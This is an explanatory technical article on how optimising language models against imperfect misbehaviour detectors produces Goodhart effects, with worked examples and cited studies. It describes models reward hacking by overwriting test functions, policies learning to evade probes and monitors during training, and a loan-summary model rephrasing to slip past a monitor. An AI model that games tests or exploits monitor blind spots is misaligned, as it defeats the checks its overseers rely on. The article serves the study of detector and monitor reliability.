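# Goodhart effects when optimising against imperfect classifiers of misbehaviour

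## What does it mean to optimise a model against a misbehaviour classifier?

A misbehaviour classifier, or detector, is a model or rule that scores an AI system's outputs for one kind of misbehaviour, such as lying to a user or cheating on a test. Developers of large language models use detectors to discard bad outputs, choose among several candidates and decide what to reward in training. Every detector makes mistakes, so some outputs that score well still contain the misbehaviour, and these mistakes matter more the harder a developer optimises for the score. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people use it as a target.

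*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes a coding environment built with a deliberate loophole. A small language model receives a programming problem and a notice that a function called run_tests() will check its answer. The model can solve the problem, or it can write its own run_tests(), which replaces the real one and earns a pass even if it does nothing. Either way, the model gets 3.0 points for passing and 0.5 for code that compiles. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model collects the reward without doing the task.

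Suppose the developer now adds a detector that scores each answer for signs of cheating. The developer wants a low rate of real cheating, but optimisation lowers the detector score, which is only a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for that rate.

### Detectors and their errors

Some detectors, called probes, are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a language model passes from one layer to the next as it computes. To build a probe, a researcher collects labelled outputs, records the activations behind them and fits the classifier to predict the labels. Wong and colleagues fitted probes at five of their model's 36 layers and kept the best. They trained their main probe for the coding task on general examples of deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), none of which came from that task.

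Other detectors read only the text. A judge is a second language model with a prompt that describes the misbehaviour and asks for a score, in this case a whole number from 0 to 10. The prompt in the coding environment described reward hacking in general terms and left out the specific loophole, since a developer would not usually know it in advance. Simple rules can also match patterns in what a model does. *FrogNano* (2026), a report on training a small coding agent, lists a rule that fires when the agent reads parts of a project's history that might reveal the answer. Most of the alarms come from innocent work, because programmers often look through old changes to find the source of a bug. The rule therefore serves only as a first filter.

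The developer turns scores into verdicts by picking a threshold and flagging every output that scores above it. The true positive rate (TPR, also called recall) is the share of misbehaving outputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. The share of flags that are correct depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of outputs that misbehave before any selection or training.

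The table below takes a hypothetical batch of 1,000 answers, 100 of which involve cheating, and applies the rates that Wong and colleagues measured for their coding probe.

| Threshold | Cheating answers flagged (of 100) | Cheating answers missed | Acceptable answers flagged (of 900) | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 13 | 87 | 7 | 13 of 20 |
| 0.48 | 51 | 49 | 86 | 51 of 137 |
| 0.29 | 88 | 12 | 357 | 88 of 445 |

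Every row uses the same probe, but a strict threshold misses most of the cheating and a loose one flags two in five acceptable answers. The base rate matters as much as the threshold. If only 10 answers in 1,000 involve cheating, the threshold of 0.48 flags about 5 of them and 95 acceptable ones. Wong and colleagues chose these thresholds to give false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on the probe's own validation data. On the coding answers, the rates were 0.8%, 9.6% and 39.7%, so an error rate measured on one set of outputs may not hold on another.

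The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common summary of a classifier's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn misbehaving output scores higher than a randomly drawn acceptable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The probe in the table has an AUROC of 0.84. But a classifier with a high AUROC can still have a poor TPR at the threshold a developer would want to use. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in tool-using agents, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the positive cases at an FPR of 2% and 18.9% at an FPR of 1%.

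Judges have similar problems and one of their own, coarse scores. Wong and colleagues compared judges on a fixed set of coding answers. Kimi K2.5 caught 87% of the cheating at an FPR of 4.7%. DeepSeek V4 Flash caught 84%, but no usable threshold brought its FPR down to the 5% target; the strictest available gave 11%.

All of these figures describe a detector whose output is not used in training. *hacktrace* (2026), which concerns detecting reward hacking while a model writes code, notes that using the detector's output as a training signal creates a feedback loop, in which optimisation alters the behaviour that the detector has to recognise.

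### How a verdict puts pressure on a model

The mildest use of the classifier is screening, in which the developer discards outputs that score above a threshold and treats the rest alike. Scoring far below the threshold therefore has no advantage over scoring just below it. The developer can screen at deployment, so that users never see flagged outputs, or during training, so that the model learns nothing from the reward on those outputs.

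In best-of-n selection, the developer samples n outputs for the same prompt and keeps the one with the lowest misbehaviour score. The model does not change, but the developer selects for lower scores even among outputs that would all have passed the threshold. A larger n lets the developer select more extreme outputs from the range the model can produce.

Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the model itself. The model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. At each step, the training program samples some outputs, computes a reward for each, and adjusts the model's weights so that outputs with above-average reward become more probable and the others less probable. After hundreds of steps, the policy may regularly produce outputs that the starting model almost never produced, which best-of-n cannot do at any practical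 n.

A detector usually enters RL as a penalty on the reward. In the coding environment, an answer that overwrites the tests earns 3.5 points. A thresholded penalty of 3.0 cuts that to 0.5 if the detector flags the answer and leaves it at 3.5 if not. A progressive penalty scales with the detector's score, so at the same weight a score of 0.9 subtracts 2.7 points and a score of 0.2 subtracts 0.6. Even an honest answer then earns more if its score is lower, so training pushes the policy to lower the detector's score across the whole range. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a cruder method for training a coding model, in which a judge examines submissions that have passed the tests and any submission it classes as a successful hack receives zero reward.

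A detector's verdict can also affect training through preference labels. Many developers have annotators mark which of two responses is better, then train the model to make the preferred kind more likely, often using a reward model, a network that predicts such choices. If annotators can see that a detector has flagged one response as a possible lie, that will influence their choice. The detector's errors then enter the training data, where they look like any other label.

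Finally, a developer can keep the detector out of training and use it as a pass-or-fail test of the finished model, for instance by refusing to release a model if the detector flags more than 2% of its answers. A detector used only for testing is called a held-out detector. A single test applies hardly any optimisation pressure. But if the developer keeps retraining until a version passes, they are using the detector to select among models, which is a slow form of best-of-n.

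It helps to have a measure of how far any of this has moved the model. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy π and the starting policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over outputs y drawn from π, of ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

KL divergence is measured here in nats. If the starting policy overwrites the tests in 1% of answers and the new one in 50%, and nothing else about the answers changes, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.99), or about 1.6 nats. For best-of-n, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate the divergence without sampling, using the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n. That gives 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. In RL, developers often subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward. This KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. Gao and colleagues use the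 word "overoptimisation" only when a developer optimises a proxy so far that the true objective suffers.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law is now a proverb about measures that become targets, but the proverb doesn't explain why the collapse happens. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms. They describe a regulator who cares about a goal G, can see only a metric M, and keeps whatever scores above some cut-off on M. Here, the regulator is the developer, G is good behaviour, and M is the detector score, inverted so that higher is better.

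Noise alone can cause regressional Goodhart. If M equals G plus a random error, the outputs with the highest M tend to have both a high G and an error that raises M. A developer who keeps the least suspicious of fifty answers will on average get one that is more honest than usual, but less honest than one would expect from its score. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable for any inexact metric.

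Extremal Goodhart arises when selection moves outputs out of the region where M tracked G. The developer may have fitted a relationship that was too simple but good enough for ordinary outputs, or the relationship may differ at the extremes. Wong and colleagues saw what looks like an example in early experiments. Simple probes, such as those that averaged activations over a whole response, were very sensitive to response length and became easy to evade as responses grew longer during training.

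Causal Goodhart comes from acting on the metric and not just selecting by it. Suppose a detector has learned to flag dishonest answers by their evasive tone. Of 1,000 answers, 200 are dishonest, and the detector flags 120 of these along with 80 of the 800 honest ones. If the developer screens out the flagged answers, 80 of the remaining 800 are dishonest, so the rate of dishonesty falls from 20% to 10%. If the developer instead trains the model against the detector, and the training only teaches the model to sound direct, the detector no longer flags anything, but the rate of dishonesty is still 20%. Screening worked because tone was correlated with honesty, but training changed the tone without making the answers more honest.

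Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where the intervention can land, and each has a counterpart here.

- The developer may set the metric directly, which they call metric manipulation. Training that teaches a direct tone to a detector of tone comes close to this.
- The intervention may fall on an intermediate link. If lying makes a model add qualifications, and the qualifications raise the detector score, then an instruction never to qualify a statement cuts the chain. The score no longer carries information about lying, and lying may go on as before.
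- It may fall on a shared cause. If hard problems lead both to cheating and to evasive explanations, a developer who switches to easy problems will probably get less of both. That is a genuine improvement. But whatever link remains between explanations and cheating now comes from other sources and is likely to be weaker, so the detector is a poorer guide to any further step.

The same flaw in a detector can do much more harm in RL than in best-of-n, because RL can change the answers a model produces, while best-of-n only selects among them. Gao and colleagues illustrate causal Goodhart with answer length. Long answers are better on average because informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model learns to favour length, and optimisation yields longer answers that are no better. One would expect this result if training lengthens the answers directly. But if a developer only picks the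 longest of several answers already drawn, the choice still favours informative ones, and quality should rise somewhat.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own. The usual example, which may be a legend, is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. Manheim and Garrabrant model such cases by adding the regulator's metric to the agent's existing goals, and a detector penalty in RL has much the same structure. In that setting, a model that wants to hide something could work out what the detector responds to and word its lies to avoid detection. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this in their 2022 experiments, because they judged their models too weak for such a strategy.

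A model can learn to evade a detector without planning to. Evasion here means a change learned in training that lowers detection while the misbehaviour continues, and it requires only that some way of avoiding detection earned more reward. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the variants of Goodhart's law also occur together. A falling detector score doesn't distinguish between these variants, and telling them apart from real improvement requires measuring the true target.

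### Why the true target is hard to measure

Test overwriting is fairly easy to measure. Wong and colleagues also ran the real tests, and counted an answer as reward hacking if it passed its own version of the tests but failed the real ones. They still needed a separate category for answers that solved the problem but also overwrote the tests. In its audit, *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts a run as an exploit attempt only if the agent carried out the action and the commands themselves show its purpose. Reviewers checked every counted finding by hand, and the count excludes eleven borderline cases. The agent's stated reasons could support a finding, but no finding depended on them.

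Lies do not leave evidence of that kind. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity in order to accomplish some outcome. Applying that label requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to accomplish, and the transcript shows neither.

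Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone. An opossum that plays dead is responding to a threat, but by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the other player will conclude. Smith and colleagues want a detector to find only the poker player's kind of deception, which can be very hard to distinguish from a conditioned response in a language model. They discuss a model trained with RL to summarise loan applications, with a reward that favoured certain nationalities and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model began describing the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have been concealing something or merely have picked up a habit of phrasing. Smith and colleagues lean towards habit, but say that only further investigation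 could settle it.

Roleplay makes the label even less clear. In one item from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who knows of a security breach and has to answer the President's questions about it. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, and MASK would label the reply dishonest. But the reply included stage directions about posture and eye contact, as in a short story, and most of the models that Smith and colleagues asked found such prompts implausible as real instructions. This evidence is suggestive at best, since they concede that asking a model whether a scene is realistic may itself prompt the doubt. In another test, the user asked Gemma 3 27B to answer a question about viruses with a single letter, having said that the correct answer would help to build a bioweapon. The model often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it was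 trying to frustrate the plan, which makes the wrong answer hard to classify as deception.

A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept to that identity under ordinary questioning. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so they think the plain instruction changed the model's belief about itself rather than just making it obey. If they are right, labelling "I am Qwen" a lie is a mistake, and a detector that doesn't flag the statement is correct.

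One partial remedy is to try to detect statements that the model believes are false, whatever its motives, but this still requires knowing its beliefs. Another is to take labels from the model's written reasoning, which sometimes states a plan to deceive. These labels count deception as honest whenever the reasoning doesn't mention it, so a test based on them cannot distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of talk about deception. Smith and colleagues see more promise in agents that act, because an action can contradict a claim. Observers can infer animals' beliefs from their actions because their motives (food, safety, mates) are mostly known, but both the beliefs and the motives of language models are uncertain.

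Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet check whether lie detectors work, not that they fail. A lie detector's TPR is the share of outputs labelled as lies that it catches. If many of those outputs are really roleplay or reflex, a high TPR may be little evidence that the detector catches the lies that matter most. A developer who trains against such a detector and sees the score fall faces the same problem again with the outputs that training has changed. This is a good reason to study optimisation first on behaviour like test overwriting, where researchers can run the real tests and count the cases. Smith and colleagues think such behaviour is worth preventing but probably closer to reflex than to strategy, so how far the lessons apply to a model that lies on purpose is an open question.

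## What does random error in the detector cost?

Random detector errors, unrelated to how badly an answer misbehaves, are enough to cause regressional Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates this effect to regression to the mean and notes that it is more commonly called the optimizer's curse. Under simple assumptions, the developer can calculate how much of a fall in the detector's score reflects a real reduction in misbehaviour.

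### How much of a lower score is real

Let T be the true severity of an answer's misbehaviour, and let the detector score be S = T + Z, where Z is noise that averages zero. Assume that T and Z are independent and normally distributed. The developer sees S and wants to know the average T among answers with that score.

For two quantities that are jointly normal, the average of one given the other lies on a straight line. Its slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the known quantity. Because T and Z are independent, the covariance of T and S is just Var(T), and the variance of S is Var(T) + Var(Z). So:

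E[T | S = s] = E[T] + (s − E[T]) × k, where k = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(Z))

Gao and colleagues give this equation for a reward, which should rise rather than fall, but the algebra is the same. They also prove that it holds approximately for noise of any shape if the noise stays within a narrow range. k is the fraction of a fall in the score that is also a fall in true severity.

Suppose severity averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the noise also has a standard deviation of 10. Then k is 0.5. In best-of-16, the lowest score is on average 25 points below the mean, and the true severity of that answer is 12.5 points below. In best-of-1,000, the score falls by 46 points and the severity by 23. The noise also increases computing time, because the noisy detector needs almost 100 draws to lower severity by 17.7 points, while a noiseless one would need 16.

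Developers rarely know these variances, but they can use a sample of trustworthy labels to measure how often the detector ranks two random answers correctly. In this model, the detector ranks 75% of pairs correctly when k is 0.5 and 90% when k is 0.90. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same assumptions to relate a reward model's accuracy to the true reward a policy loses by training on it.

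A developer who knows k can correct for the noise by shrinking every score towards the mean. *Embedded Agency* points out that this improves the estimate but not necessarily the outcome, because the score contains no more information than before. Shrinking leaves the ranking unchanged if all the scores are equally noisy, but it can change which answer is chosen if some are noisier than others. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 15 for long answers and 5 for short ones, a long answer that scores 25 has an expected severity of about 42 and a short answer that scores 35 has an expected severity of 38, so the short answer is the better pick.

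Under these assumptions, more selection never makes the target worse on average. The slope k is positive and the same at every score, so lowering the score by one point always lowers expected severity by k points. Returns diminish because each further point takes more draws. The first 16 draws lower severity by 12.5 points, and the next 984 lower it by only another 10. An individual pick can be worse than the one it replaces, but a developer who stops early to avoid harm from this kind of noise gives up a small average improvement.

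Gao and colleagues use this property as a test. In their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell while the proxy kept rising, which the equation rules out. They conclude that either the noise broke the assumptions or another variant of Goodhart's law was involved.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the same model by examining the correlation between the measure and the goal among the answers that survive selection. As selection gets stricter, this correlation tends to zero extremely slowly if the noise is normal, but selection can do harm if the noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are more common. In the example above, the correlation between score and severity is 0.71 across all answers, about 0.30 among the best-scoring 1% and about 0.22 among the best-scoring 0.01%. A developer who checks only the selected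 answers might think that the detector has nearly stopped working, although selecting on it still helps.

### Screening, and why a second detector may add little

With yes-or-no verdicts, the calculation uses Bayes' rule. For a base rate b, the share of misbehaviour among the outputs that pass screening is:

b(1 − TPR) / [b(1 − TPR) + (1 − b)(1 − FPR)]

A hypothetical developer screens 1,000 answers, 20% of which misbehave, using detector A, which has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. Of the 200 misbehaving answers, A flags 180 and misses 20. Of the 800 acceptable ones, it flags 40 and passes 760. The developer keeps the 780 unflagged answers, of which 20 misbehave, so screening cuts the rate of misbehaviour from 20% to 2.6%.

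The developer then screens the 780 survivors with detector B, which has the same TPR and FPR. If B's errors are independent of A's, as in a simulation that flips correct verdicts at random, B misses 2 of the 20 misbehaving survivors and passes 722 of the other 760, which lowers the misbehaviour rate to 0.3%. If the developer instead runs A again and it makes the same errors, the second run flags nothing new and the rate stays at 2.6%. A judge that generates new reasoning on each run may correct some chance errors the second time, but it will probably repeat any that come from a gap in the model's knowledge.

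Most pairs of detectors fall between these cases, and recent work on language-model judges suggests roughly where. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

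In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), language models judged which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The average was only 0.07 for pairs of one frontier model and one small open-weight model.

The table applies these correlations to A and B, each with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%.

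| Correlation between the detectors' errors | Misbehaving answers left (of 200) | Acceptable answers left (of 800) | Misbehaviour among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2 | 722 | 0.3% |
| 0.07 | 3 | 725 | 0.4% |
| 0.39 | 9 | 737 | 1.2% |
| 0.56 | 12 | 743 | 1.6% |
| 1 (identical) | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |

These judges compared sentences and responses rather than looking for lies or cheating, so their correlations are only a rough guide. The table's figures are also calculated as if the correlation were the same for misbehaving and acceptable answers.

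Whether a second detector shares A's errors can matter as much as its accuracy. Suppose the developer runs a weak detector after A, with a TPR of only 60% but errors that are independent of A's. It misses 8 of the 20 misbehaving survivors, which leaves a misbehaviour rate of 1.1% among the answers that pass both detectors. A much stronger detector has a TPR of 95%, but A also missed all 10 of the misbehaving answers it misses, and it raises the same false alarms as A, so it leaves a rate of 1.3%.

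Choosing a second detector from another company may not reduce the errors it shares with the first. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different providers (0.42) as between Gemini models (0.40), but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models with the same developer or base architecture. Both studies found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. The accuracy of each detector also matters. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five open-weight ones, the panel had more independent information than the trio of GPT, Claude and Grok, but its majority vote was right slightly less often (91.5% against 93.3%).

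Averaging the scores of many detectors runs into the same limit. If m detectors have errors with correlation r, their average has as much noise as the average of m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent detectors. Kohli's nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges by this formula, and no number of judges with that correlation could be equivalent to more than 2.6. In the earlier example with k = 0.5, averaging nine detectors would raise k to 0.90 if their errors were independent, but to only 0.69 if their errors had a correlation of 0.39.

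### When misbehaviour becomes rare

When 20% of answers misbehave, detector A flags 220 answers in 1,000, 180 of them correctly. Suppose training then reduces the share of misbehaving answers to 1%, and A's error rates stay the same. In 1,000 new answers, A flags 9 of the 10 misbehaving ones and about 50 acceptable ones, so 85% of its flags are false. If each flag reduces the policy's reward, most of the penalties now fall on acceptable answers. Training will then push the policy away from whatever caused the false alarms, which might be a cautious tone or an unusual way of writing code.

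The share of correct flags is b·TPR / (b·TPR + (1 − b)·FPR), where b is the base rate, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses this formula to evaluate language-model monitors at realistic base rates. Combining detectors can lower this share. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble whose FPR is 9.4 times as high. If 1% of images are AI-generated, 57% of the single detector's flags are correct, compared with 13% of the ensemble's.

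The share of all answers that A flags starts at 22% and falls to 5.9% when 1% of answers misbehave. Even with no misbehaviour, A would flag 5%, so a drop to 2% couldn't come from better behaviour alone. The acceptable answers must have changed so that fewer of them trigger false alarms, and the remaining misbehaviour may also have become harder to detect.

Something similar happens to continuous scores. As behaviour improves, answers differ less in true severity, but the noise stays the same. If the standard deviation of severity falls from 10 to 3, k falls from 0.5 to 0.08, so lowering the score by ten points lowers severity by less than one point. This is still a gain, but it may no longer outweigh the harm that the extra pressure does to the rest of the answer.

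### A historical case: toxicity filters

Perspective API is a free classifier from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that scores the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines toxic comments as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable ones that are likely to make people leave a discussion. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) used Perspective and other classifiers to reduce the toxicity of a 1.4-billion-parameter language model.

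One method removed training documents with high Perspective scores; the strictest threshold, 0.05, kept only 22% of the documents. Another filtered outputs with a separate classifier, drawing up to four continuations of a prompt and keeping the first to score below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring of the four if none did. A third method steered the model's activations away from toxicity during generation. With the strictest data filter and output filtering combined, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a non-toxic prompt scored above 0.5 fell from 44% to 1%.

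Welbl and colleagues then had people rate 300 continuations for each setting, with at least three raters from a pool of 49 judging each one. High classifier scores had become rare, so the researchers oversampled high-scoring continuations and weighted the ratings to compensate. Average toxicity according to the raters also fell, largely in step with the classifier's scores. Optimising the proxy had improved the true target, as one would expect if the classifier's errors were mostly noise.

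High scores, however, had become much less informative. After strong mitigation, raters considered most of the continuations that scored above 0.75 to be acceptable. The evidence is weakest for the setting that combined all three methods, which left only three samples in the top band, and raters agreed only moderately with one another across the study. The correlation between raters and Perspective was 0.49 for the original model, 0.30 after the strictest data filter and 0.17 with output filtering added, but it returned to 0.49 when steering was added too.

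Rarity explains part of this, but the errors were also not random. Among continuations that scored above 0.5, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of those from the original model and 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest data filter. One of the researchers checked 50 continuations and judged 32% false alarms, 34% toxic and the rest unclear. Data filtering also made the model worse at predicting text in general, more so for text about actresses than about actors, and for tweets in African-American English than in White-aligned English. The independence assumption fails here because the classifier's errors depend on subject and dialect, so the harm falls on particular kinds of acceptable text.

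Later work has mostly been more critical of the classifier. The toxicity dataset paper *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reports criticism that Perspective relies too much on surface patterns such as swear words, which leads to many false positives. In *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study the tool, which Jigsaw will shut down at the end of 2026. Among other problems, they describe how Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every update. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

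Hartmann and colleagues also dispute the claim, which Welbl and colleagues relied on, that a Perspective score is a calibrated probability that the text is toxic. According to Jigsaw's documentation, the scores are relative to a dataset in which half the texts are toxic. If a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity in such a dataset, by Bayes' rule it means about a 2% chance where only 1% of texts are toxic.

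Their most serious complaint is that researchers used Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the resulting models. This is much like running detector A twice, because the test cannot reveal the filter's errors. The human ratings that Welbl and colleagues collected are closer to an independent second detector, but perhaps not fully independent, since the raters used a lightly adapted version of Perspective's annotation instructions.

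## When does a better detector score begin to mean worse behaviour?

If a detector's errors are well-behaved noise, every further fall in its score brings some real fall in misbehaviour. That holds only if the noise is the same for all answers. If some kinds of misbehaviour get unusually low scores, a developer who selects hard enough will mostly select those, which is called extremal Goodhart. According to *Embedded Agency*, it is harder to anticipate than the regressional variant because it involves a sharp change that typical outputs do not show.

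### The odds of misbehaviour at a given score

Let b be the base rate, f_M(s) the density of score s among misbehaving answers and f_A(s) its density among acceptable ones. (A density measures how common a score is within its group.) Bayes' rule then gives:

odds of misbehaviour at score s = [b / (1 − b)] × [f_M(s) / f_A(s)]

If 20% of answers involve misbehaviour, the prior odds of misbehaviour are 1 to 4. When a score is ten times as common among acceptable answers as among those involving misbehaviour, the odds at that score are 1 to 40, so 2.4% of the answers with that score involve misbehaviour. When a score is instead five times as common among answers involving misbehaviour, the odds are 5 to 4, and the share is 56%.

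As n grows, best-of-n returns answers with lower scores, so its misbehaviour rate increasingly depends on the density ratio at the lowest scores. The AUROC hardly measures this ratio because it compares random pairs of answers, few of which have extreme scores.

Two hypothetical detectors each have an AUROC of 0.81, and both give acceptable answers normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first gives misbehaving answers normally distributed scores with a mean of 1.26 and the same standard deviation. If 20% of all answers misbehave, 3.1% of those that score −1 on this detector do, and 0.3% of those that score −3. The second detector gives misbehaving answers a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, perhaps because some are blatant and others very polished. The share that misbehave is then 6.3% at −1, but 33% at −3 and 81% at −4. Only about one answer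 in 430 scores below −3 on the second detector, so a developer will hardly ever see one among four candidates but usually will among 1,000.

### Best-of-n with three kinds of answer

For a simpler example, suppose 80% of a model's answers to a prompt are honest, 19% contain misbehaviour that the detector flags, and 1% contain misbehaviour that the detector scores as cleaner than the honest answers. This detector is excellent by the usual measures. It flags 95% of misbehaving answers and no honest ones, and its AUROC is 0.95.

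Best-of-n returns a misbehaving answer if at least one of the n draws is of the clean-scoring kind, which has probability 1 − 0.99^n. It also does so if all n draws are of the flagged kind, which has probability 0.19^n. The two events cannot happen together, so the probabilities add:

misbehaviour rate = 1 − 0.99^n + 0.19^n

| n | All draws flagged | At least one clean-scoring misbehaviour | Misbehaviour rate |
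|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 1% | 20% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 23 | almost 0 | 21% | 21% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 63% | 63% |

The best number of draws is n = 3. The first few draws help because they make it less likely that every candidate is bad, but each draw after the third mainly adds another chance of finding the misbehaviour that the detector scores best. From n = 23 onwards, the developer would do better not to select at all, even though the average detector score improves with every extra draw.

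The turning point depends on how rare the clean-scoring misbehaviour is. If it makes up 0.1% of answers and the flagged kind 19.9%, the overall misbehaviour rate falls to a minimum of 0.5% at n = 5 and doesn't exceed its original 20% until n = 224. Rarity also makes the problem hard to find in advance. If a kind of misbehaviour makes up 1% of answers, a developer who labels 100 random answers has a 37% chance of seeing no examples of it.

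The result is different if the developer screens the same answers, discarding any that the detector flags and drawing again until one passes. Of every 81 answers that pass, 80 are honest and one is not, so the misbehaviour rate is 1.2%. Sampling for longer does not change this rate.

### Why a threshold and a maximum differ

When every answer that passes a threshold is accepted, the different kinds of passing answer keep the relative proportions they had before screening. Choosing only the cleanest-scoring answer favours whichever kind scores cleanest, even if it is very rare, and a rare kind is almost certain to appear with enough samples.

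Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a general version for verifiers, which are like detectors except that a high score indicates a correct answer rather than misbehaviour. The proof assumes that the candidates for a given task are drawn independently. If the developer picks at random among accepted answers, the success rate tends to the verifier's precision, the share of all accepted answers that are correct. If the developer picks the answer with the top score, the success rate tends to the precision at the top end of the scale, provided that this precision converges to a limit.

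Choosing the candidate answer with the highest verifier score can work better or worse than relying on a language-model judge. Iyengar tested a score that combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the top-scoring of 4 to 64 candidates was correct 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject verdicts from language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the top-scoring candidate was correct only about 43% of the time, and a single judge call did better (46–49%).

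The limit can also be read from the ROC curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold moves. The curve's slope at any point is the density ratio f_M/f_A at that threshold. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that, for verifiers, only the slope at one corner of the curve matters once n is large. For a detector this is the top-right corner, where it flags nearly everything and only outputs with the cleanest scores pass. The proof requires the curve to be smooth there.

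They also prove that rejection sampling, which redraws until an answer passes, ends up with the same accuracy as best-of-n when the developer increases computing time by making the threshold stricter. The 1.2% above assumes a fixed threshold, which keeps the precision constant. In the three-kinds example, a threshold that passed only the 1% of answers scored cleanest would return misbehaviour every time, after an average of 100 draws.

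Another of their theorems implies that a developer cannot reliably extrapolate from tests at small n. Whatever accuracies the developer has observed up to some budget, some scoring functions consistent with them lead to perfect accuracy in the limit, and others lead to zero. If the density ratio always rises with the score, accuracy cannot fall, but it may stop improving at once or rise all the way to 100%. In their experiments on a school mathematics question, several verifiers gave similar gains at first and then diverged.

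The floor of 1.2% applies only to a single prompt with a fixed mix of answers. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that the problems that need many attempts tend to be the hard ones, where a larger share of accepted answers are wrong. Suppose that half of a developer's prompts have the mix above, and that on the other half 5% of answers are honest, 94% are flagged and 1% misbehave but pass. With one draw per prompt, 2.3% of the answers that pass misbehave. If the developer redraws until every prompt has an answer, the share rises to 9.0%, because hard prompts then supply half of the passing answers and one in six of those misbehaves.

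Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect of retrying until a solution passes on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They used the benchmark's own tests as the verifier and a more thorough set to judge whether solutions were correct. They gave one point for a correct solution, deducted points for a wrong one that passed, and gave nothing if no solution passed. Even with free computation, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and with weak models and large deductions it was sometimes zero.

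Iyengar shows that asking a judge several times and taking the majority verdict raises precision only if it multiplies the acceptance rate of correct answers by more than that of wrong ones. On GPQA, moving from one call to nine multiplied these rates by 1.07 and 0.75 respectively, a clear gain. On MATH-500, the factors were 1.026 for correct answers and 1.052 for wrong ones, so more votes did not help. A third of the wrong answers had been accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

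### Thin and thick tails

So far, better scores have come to mean worse behaviour because a separate kind of misbehaviour got clean scores. This can also happen when the detector's errors are independent of behaviour, if very large errors are common enough. Suppose acceptable answers have a true severity of 0 and misbehaving ones a severity of 2, and the detector adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both. The base rate of misbehaviour is again 20%. The table shows the share of misbehaviour at each score for three shapes of noise.

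| Score | Normal noise | Exponential tails | Power-law tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| −2 | 0.06% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| −5 | under 0.001% | 1.5% | 6.3% |
| −10 | under 0.001% | 1.5% | 10.8% |
| Limit | 0% | 1.5% | 20% |

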